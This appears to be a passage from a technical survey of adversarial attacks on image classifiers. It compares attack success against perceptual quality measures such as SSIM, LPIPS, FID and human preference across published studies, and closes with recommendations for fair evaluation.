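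The attack therefore has to search for c separately for each image. In the pseudo-code of *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018), testing each value of c requires a complete optimisation run. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) notes that the attack is often much slower than others and that fixing c speeds it up.

When κ is zero, the adversarial image lies at the border between two labels, where a tiny further change can undo the attack. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, saw this with Latent-HSJA, an attack that moves along the border towards the original image. Many of its images returned to their original class when saved as 8-bit files. ResNet-50 still classified 37.9% of the images correctly with 360 queries per image, and 45.2% with 7,200 queries, which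 brought the images closer to the originals. A larger κ makes the misclassification more likely to survive small changes, but requires altering the image more.

### A weight that adjusts itself

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *A Perceptual Distortion Reduction Framework*, apply the penalty to a quality score instead of a norm. Their method, PDR, can be added to any iterative attack. It maximises the attack's usual loss plus a weighted SSIM term, and updates the weight λ after every step:

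$$\max_{x'} \; L_{mis}(x') + \lambda_k\left(\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') - T\right), \qquad \lambda_{k+1} = \lambda_k - r\left(\mathrm{SSIM}(x, x') - T\right)$$

T is the desired SSIM and r is a step size. If T is 0.96 and the image's SSIM has dropped to 0.90, λ rises by 0.06r and the next steps give more weight to quality. If SSIM is above T, λ falls and the attack becomes more aggressive. An implementation should keep λ from going below zero, because a negative weight would reward damage to the image.

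With this update, the penalty works largely like a budget again, but on SSIM. When T was set to 0.92, 0.96 and 0.98, the attacks' average SSIM was 0.918, 0.958 and 0.974. When T was 0.999, the average reached only 0.984. Yang and colleagues also tried eight fixed weights between 400 and 9,999, which gave better results than no penalty but worse results than the adjustable weight.

The table compares settings with similar success rates against MobileNet-v2, which the attacks did not use to compute gradients. MI-FGSM is BIM with momentum, which carries earlier gradients into each step. DIM randomly transforms the image before computing the gradient.

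| Attack | Success rate | SSIM | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM, 8/255 | 80.6% | 0.872 | 0.255 |
| MI-FGSM with PDR, T = 0.98 | 80.2% | 0.974 | 0.228 |
| DIM, 8/255 | 81.7% | 0.794 | 0.265 |
| DIM with PDR, T = 0.96 | 83.8% | 0.957 | 0.177 |

In both pairs, PDR removes about four fifths of the shortfall in SSIM, the score it optimises. LPIPS, which it does not optimise, drops by only a tenth for MI-FGSM and a third for DIM. The perceptual improvement is probably real, but much smaller than the gain in SSIM, and Yang and colleagues did not test it with human viewers.

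### From single results to curves

Running a budget attack at several budgets gives a curve of success against visual quality. An attack that minimises distance produces a curve from a single run, because it finds the smallest successful distance for each image. If five images need 1, 2, 3, 5 and 9 levels, the success rate is 60% at a budget of 4 levels and 100% at 9.

*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) plots such a curve for an L∞ version of the Carlini and Wagner attack. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attack tried every combination of 7 weights and 25 distance thresholds, running up to 2,000 steps for each. Because this could take 350,000 steps per image, the test used only 100 images.

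The two methods can have the same success rate but produce very different images. At a budget of 9 levels, BIM may change pixels by the full 9 levels in all five images, even the one that needed only 1. The minimum-distance attack changes them by an average of 4 levels. Stopping BIM as soon as it succeeds reduces this difference.

Testing each attack at only one perturbation budget cannot show which attack is better. If one attack succeeds on 80% of images with a human preference rate of 40%, and another succeeds on 95% with a rate of 25%, raising the first attack's budget until it also succeeds on 95% could leave its preference rate above or below 25%. Comparing attacks at the same ε does not solve this problem. Yang and colleagues consider that comparison unfair because some attacks change more pixels than others within the same limit.

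### An undefended model that is too easy

Xu, Tao and Zhang compared D2B, which limits activations by their quantiles, with BIM and six other methods, running each attack at several settings. The table shows targeted attacks on an ordinary ResNet-50. The number after BIM is its budget as a percentage of 255, so BIM8 allows about 20 levels rather than 8. The number after D2B is the share of BIM4's quantile change that D2B allows.

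| Setting | Human preference rate | SSIM | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIM1 (2.6 levels) | 50% | 0.99 | 100% |
| BIM2 (5.1 levels) | 45% | 0.96 | 100% |
| BIM4 (10.2 levels) | 27% | 0.88 | 100% |
| BIM8 (20.4 levels) | 9% | 0.73 | 100% |
| D2B10 | 52% | 0.99 | 93% |
| D2B20 | 49% | 0.97 | 100% |
| D2B30 | 45% | 0.96 | 100% |
| D2B40 | 39% | 0.96 | 100% |
| D2B50 | 43% | 0.95 | 100% |

BIM1 succeeds on every image, and people choose its pictures as often as the originals. BIM's larger budgets add visible noise without increasing success, so comparing only D2B10 with BIM8 would make D2B seem far less visible for a small loss of success. Because no method can improve on BIM1's results, this target can't show which method is better.

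Each preference rate comes from about 300 answers, so its margin of error is roughly 6 percentage points. The difference between BIM1 and D2B10 is therefore too small to matter, as is D2B50's apparent improvement over D2B40.

Nearly every strong setting succeeds, so Xu, Tao and Zhang also compare the attacks by confidence, measured as the target label's lead over the next label in logits. BIM4 and D2B40 both give the target a lead of about 80 points, but people preferred D2B40's pictures more often (39% against 27%). D2B40's advantage matters only to an attacker who needs such a large lead, and in their tests the large lead did little to help attacks transfer to other networks. A second ResNet-50 gave BIM4's pictures the target label in 37 cases out of 100, but three other kinds of network did so in at most one.

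### A robust model that separates the attacks

The same paper also reports untargeted attacks on a robust ResNet-152, which count as successful only if the true label is no longer among the model's five most likely answers. FS1 is the style attack applied to an early layer of VGG16, and SM500 is 500 steps of the colour attack by Bhattad and colleagues.

| Setting | Success rate | Human preference rate |
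|---|---|---|
| BIM2 | 37% | about 36% |
| BIM4 | 58% | 30% |
| FS1 | 66% | about 36% |
| D2B10 | 61–70% | 42% |
| D2B40 | 97% | 36% |
| SM500 | 100% | 4% |

Doubling BIM's budget raises its success rate by 21 points, but people prefer its images less often. At a preference rate of about 36%, D2B succeeds on almost every image and BIM on just over a third. That difference is far too large to be sampling error, although the paper's figures are inexact, with D2B40's preference rate given as 36% in one place and 41% in another.

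Besides robust training, the second experiment differs from the first in using a deeper network, not requiring the attacker to produce a particular label, and defining success more strictly. The comparison also doesn't cover every way of hiding pixel changes. Xu, Tao and Zhang could not get the sparse attack by Croce and Hein, which avoids changing plain areas and edges, to work at this scale on the robust model.

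### What makes success more expensive

**A specified target label.** An untargeted attack can settle for whichever wrong label is closest. If d_t is the smallest change that produces label t, the smallest untargeted change is

$$d_{any} = \min_{t \neq y} d_t$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog must change by 2 levels to be classified as "wolf", 5 to be classified as "fox" and 14 to be classified as "teapot". An untargeted attack needs 2 levels, while a targeted attack needs between 2 and 14, depending on the target label. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for the easiest target, the hardest and a random one. On ImageNet, they estimate the easiest and hardest from 100 random labels because trying all 1,000 would take too long.

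**Transfer to an unseen model.** The border between two labels runs in a different place in each model. An attacker who cannot measure it on the target has to overshoot it on the substitute. Yang and colleagues' results for MI-FGSM against MobileNet-v2 show how much this costs:

| Budget | Success rate | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 38.7% | 0.987 |
| 4/255 | 60.4% | 0.958 |
| 8/255 | 80.6% | 0.872 |
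| 16/255 | 92.7% | 0.686 |

With access to the gradients of ResNet-50, BIM needed less than 3 levels to produce a chosen label on every image. In the transfer attack, some images still received the correct label at 16 levels.

Access to the target's output probabilities can make up for missing gradients. Chen, Cheng and colleagues attacked eleven models with up to 720 queries per image and reduced the models' average accuracy to 12.1%, with an FID of 59.6. The strongest transfer attack in their comparison reduced accuracy to 17.7%, with an FID of 72.0.

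Robust training mainly makes attacks harder when they use the kinds of change seen in training. BIM4 succeeded 100% of the time on the ordinary ResNet-50 but 58% of the time on the robust ResNet-152, even though the second task did not require a particular label. Chen, Cheng and colleagues instead edit the latent code of a diffusion model, which can alter pixels far beyond the usual limits. With 360 queries, their attack reduced the average accuracy of four adversarially trained models to 15.5%, compared with 21.3% for the eleven ordinary ones, at almost the same FID. These four are older models trained on single-step attacks, so a modern robust model might resist better.

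### Why changes to robust models look like content

Suppose cats and dogs differ in two ways in the training photographs. A faint pattern in the fur changes pixels by 4 levels, and the shape of the ears changes some pixels by 60. An ordinary classifier can use both. With a budget of 8 levels, an attacker can replace the cat pattern with the dog pattern, and people see at most a little grain. Robust training exposes the model to such changes, so the model learns to rely on the ears. The attacker then has to make the ears look more like a dog's, which people may notice as a change to the animal rather than as noise.

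In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) provide some evidence for this account. They started from random noise and adjusted it until a CIFAR-10 network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. On ordinary networks, a very small change was enough, and the result still looked like noise. On the most robust of their 18 networks, the squared L2 distance from the starting image was around 600, or about 113 levels per pixel value, so almost nothing of that image was left.

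For a network with 71% robust accuracy, some of the pictures were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. None were recognisable for a network with 43% robust accuracy, and even the best networks produced noise for many classes. Salvatore and colleagues found that distances from noise are a good guide to distances from real photographs. They did not examine how photographs look when altered within a small budget, so applying their results to ordinary attacks is an inference. It is consistent with what Bartoldson and colleagues found: about a tenth of the images they altered to attack their best robust model no longer showed the original class.

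An altered ear can look perfectly natural, so people asked to pick out the fake picture may miss it, even though the change has made the original label wrong. Anyone who attacks a robust model should therefore have people check the labels as well as look for artefacts.

### A larger budget that barely moves FID

Chen, Cheng and colleagues also varied the budget of their own attack. The attack adds some noise to a photograph's latent code, then changes the code before and after each of five denoising steps. The budget limits how much each number in the code can change in one update, and the attack makes up to six updates.

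Raising the budget from 0.02 to 0.1 cut the average accuracy of two classifiers, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, from 78.9% to 22.4%. FID rose only from 57.7 to 59.9, so by these figures the attack became much more effective with almost no loss in quality.

The increase in FID is small but probably not random, since FID varied by at most 0.1 between runs with different random seeds. But the weakest attack had an FID of 57.8, the same as the untouched photographs, even though its images had passed through Stable Diffusion's encoder, five denoising steps and the decoder, which together normally change an image's pixels noticeably. FID does not capture such changes because it does not compare each image with its original.

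Scores for individual images suggest some loss, but the paper reports them only for the larger budget. The closest substitute for the weak setting is Latent-SimBA, which changes one number in the latent code at a time and left average accuracy at 79.6%.

| Attack, 60 queries per update | Accuracy left | PSNR | LPIPS | DISTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent-SimBA | 79.6% | 24.5 dB | 0.077 | 0.085 |
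| Latent-ZOsignSGD | 21.3% | 23.3 dB | 0.108 | 0.118 |

The budget experiment uses Latent-ZOsignSGD, whose LPIPS and DISTS are each about 40% higher than those of the nearly ineffective attack. The two attacks' PSNR values differ much less, and both correspond to pixel changes of at least 15 levels. This suggests that compression and redrawing cause most of the pixel change whether or not the attack works.

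FID does respond to some kinds of damage. When the researchers steered the denoising strongly towards a competing class, FID rose by 5.4 to 9.3 and LPIPS by 0.04 to 0.06. In the budget experiment, therefore, the pictures most likely still looked like photographs as a set but individually lost some fidelity. The study had no human raters, so whether people would notice the loss is unknown.

Some of the attack's gains may come without any loss of perceptual quality. Doubling the number of queries reduced accuracy from 21.3% to 12.1%, while LPIPS and PSNR hardly changed. A better search finds more effective perturbations of the same size, so the trade-off between success and quality applies to a given amount of searching.

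### Why the trade-off disappears between attacks

Strengthening an attack on the same photographs usually makes it more successful and its changes more visible. This pattern may not hold across different attacks, because in some of them much of the visible change does little to fool the model. On the undefended ResNet-50, the sparse attack was both less successful and easier to see than BIM1. It produced the target label on 1% of images and had a preference rate of 20%, compared with 100% and 50% for BIM1.

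Differences between photographs can also hide the trade-off. In the SCOOTER experiments, an image's human rating had almost no relation to the number of other classifiers it fooled. Suppose that changing one photograph by 2 levels fools three classifiers and changing it by 4 fools four, while a harder photograph needs a change of 8 levels to fool one classifier and 12 to fool two. Within each photograph, a larger change fools more classifiers. But if an attack at one setting changes the easy photograph by 4 levels and the hard one by 12, the photograph with the more visible change fools fewer classifiers.

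Even if perceptual quality and attack success are only weakly correlated across images or attacks, increasing the strength of a particular attack may still make it more visible.

### What a fair comparison has to report

- The target models, the photographs and the attacker's goal, including whether success means a wrong first answer or the absence of the true label from the top five. All attacks should face the same task.
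- What each attacker can use: gradients, output probabilities or only a substitute model. The number of queries and the computing time belong here as well.
- Success and visual quality at several settings of each attack, measured on saved 8-bit files. At least one target should be hard enough that the weakest setting does not already succeed on every image.
- Human results for the photographs on which all the attacks succeed, with margins of error and the corresponding result for unaltered pictures.
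- How often people still see the original class, especially when the target is a robust model.
- At least one quality score for individual images that none of the attacks optimised.
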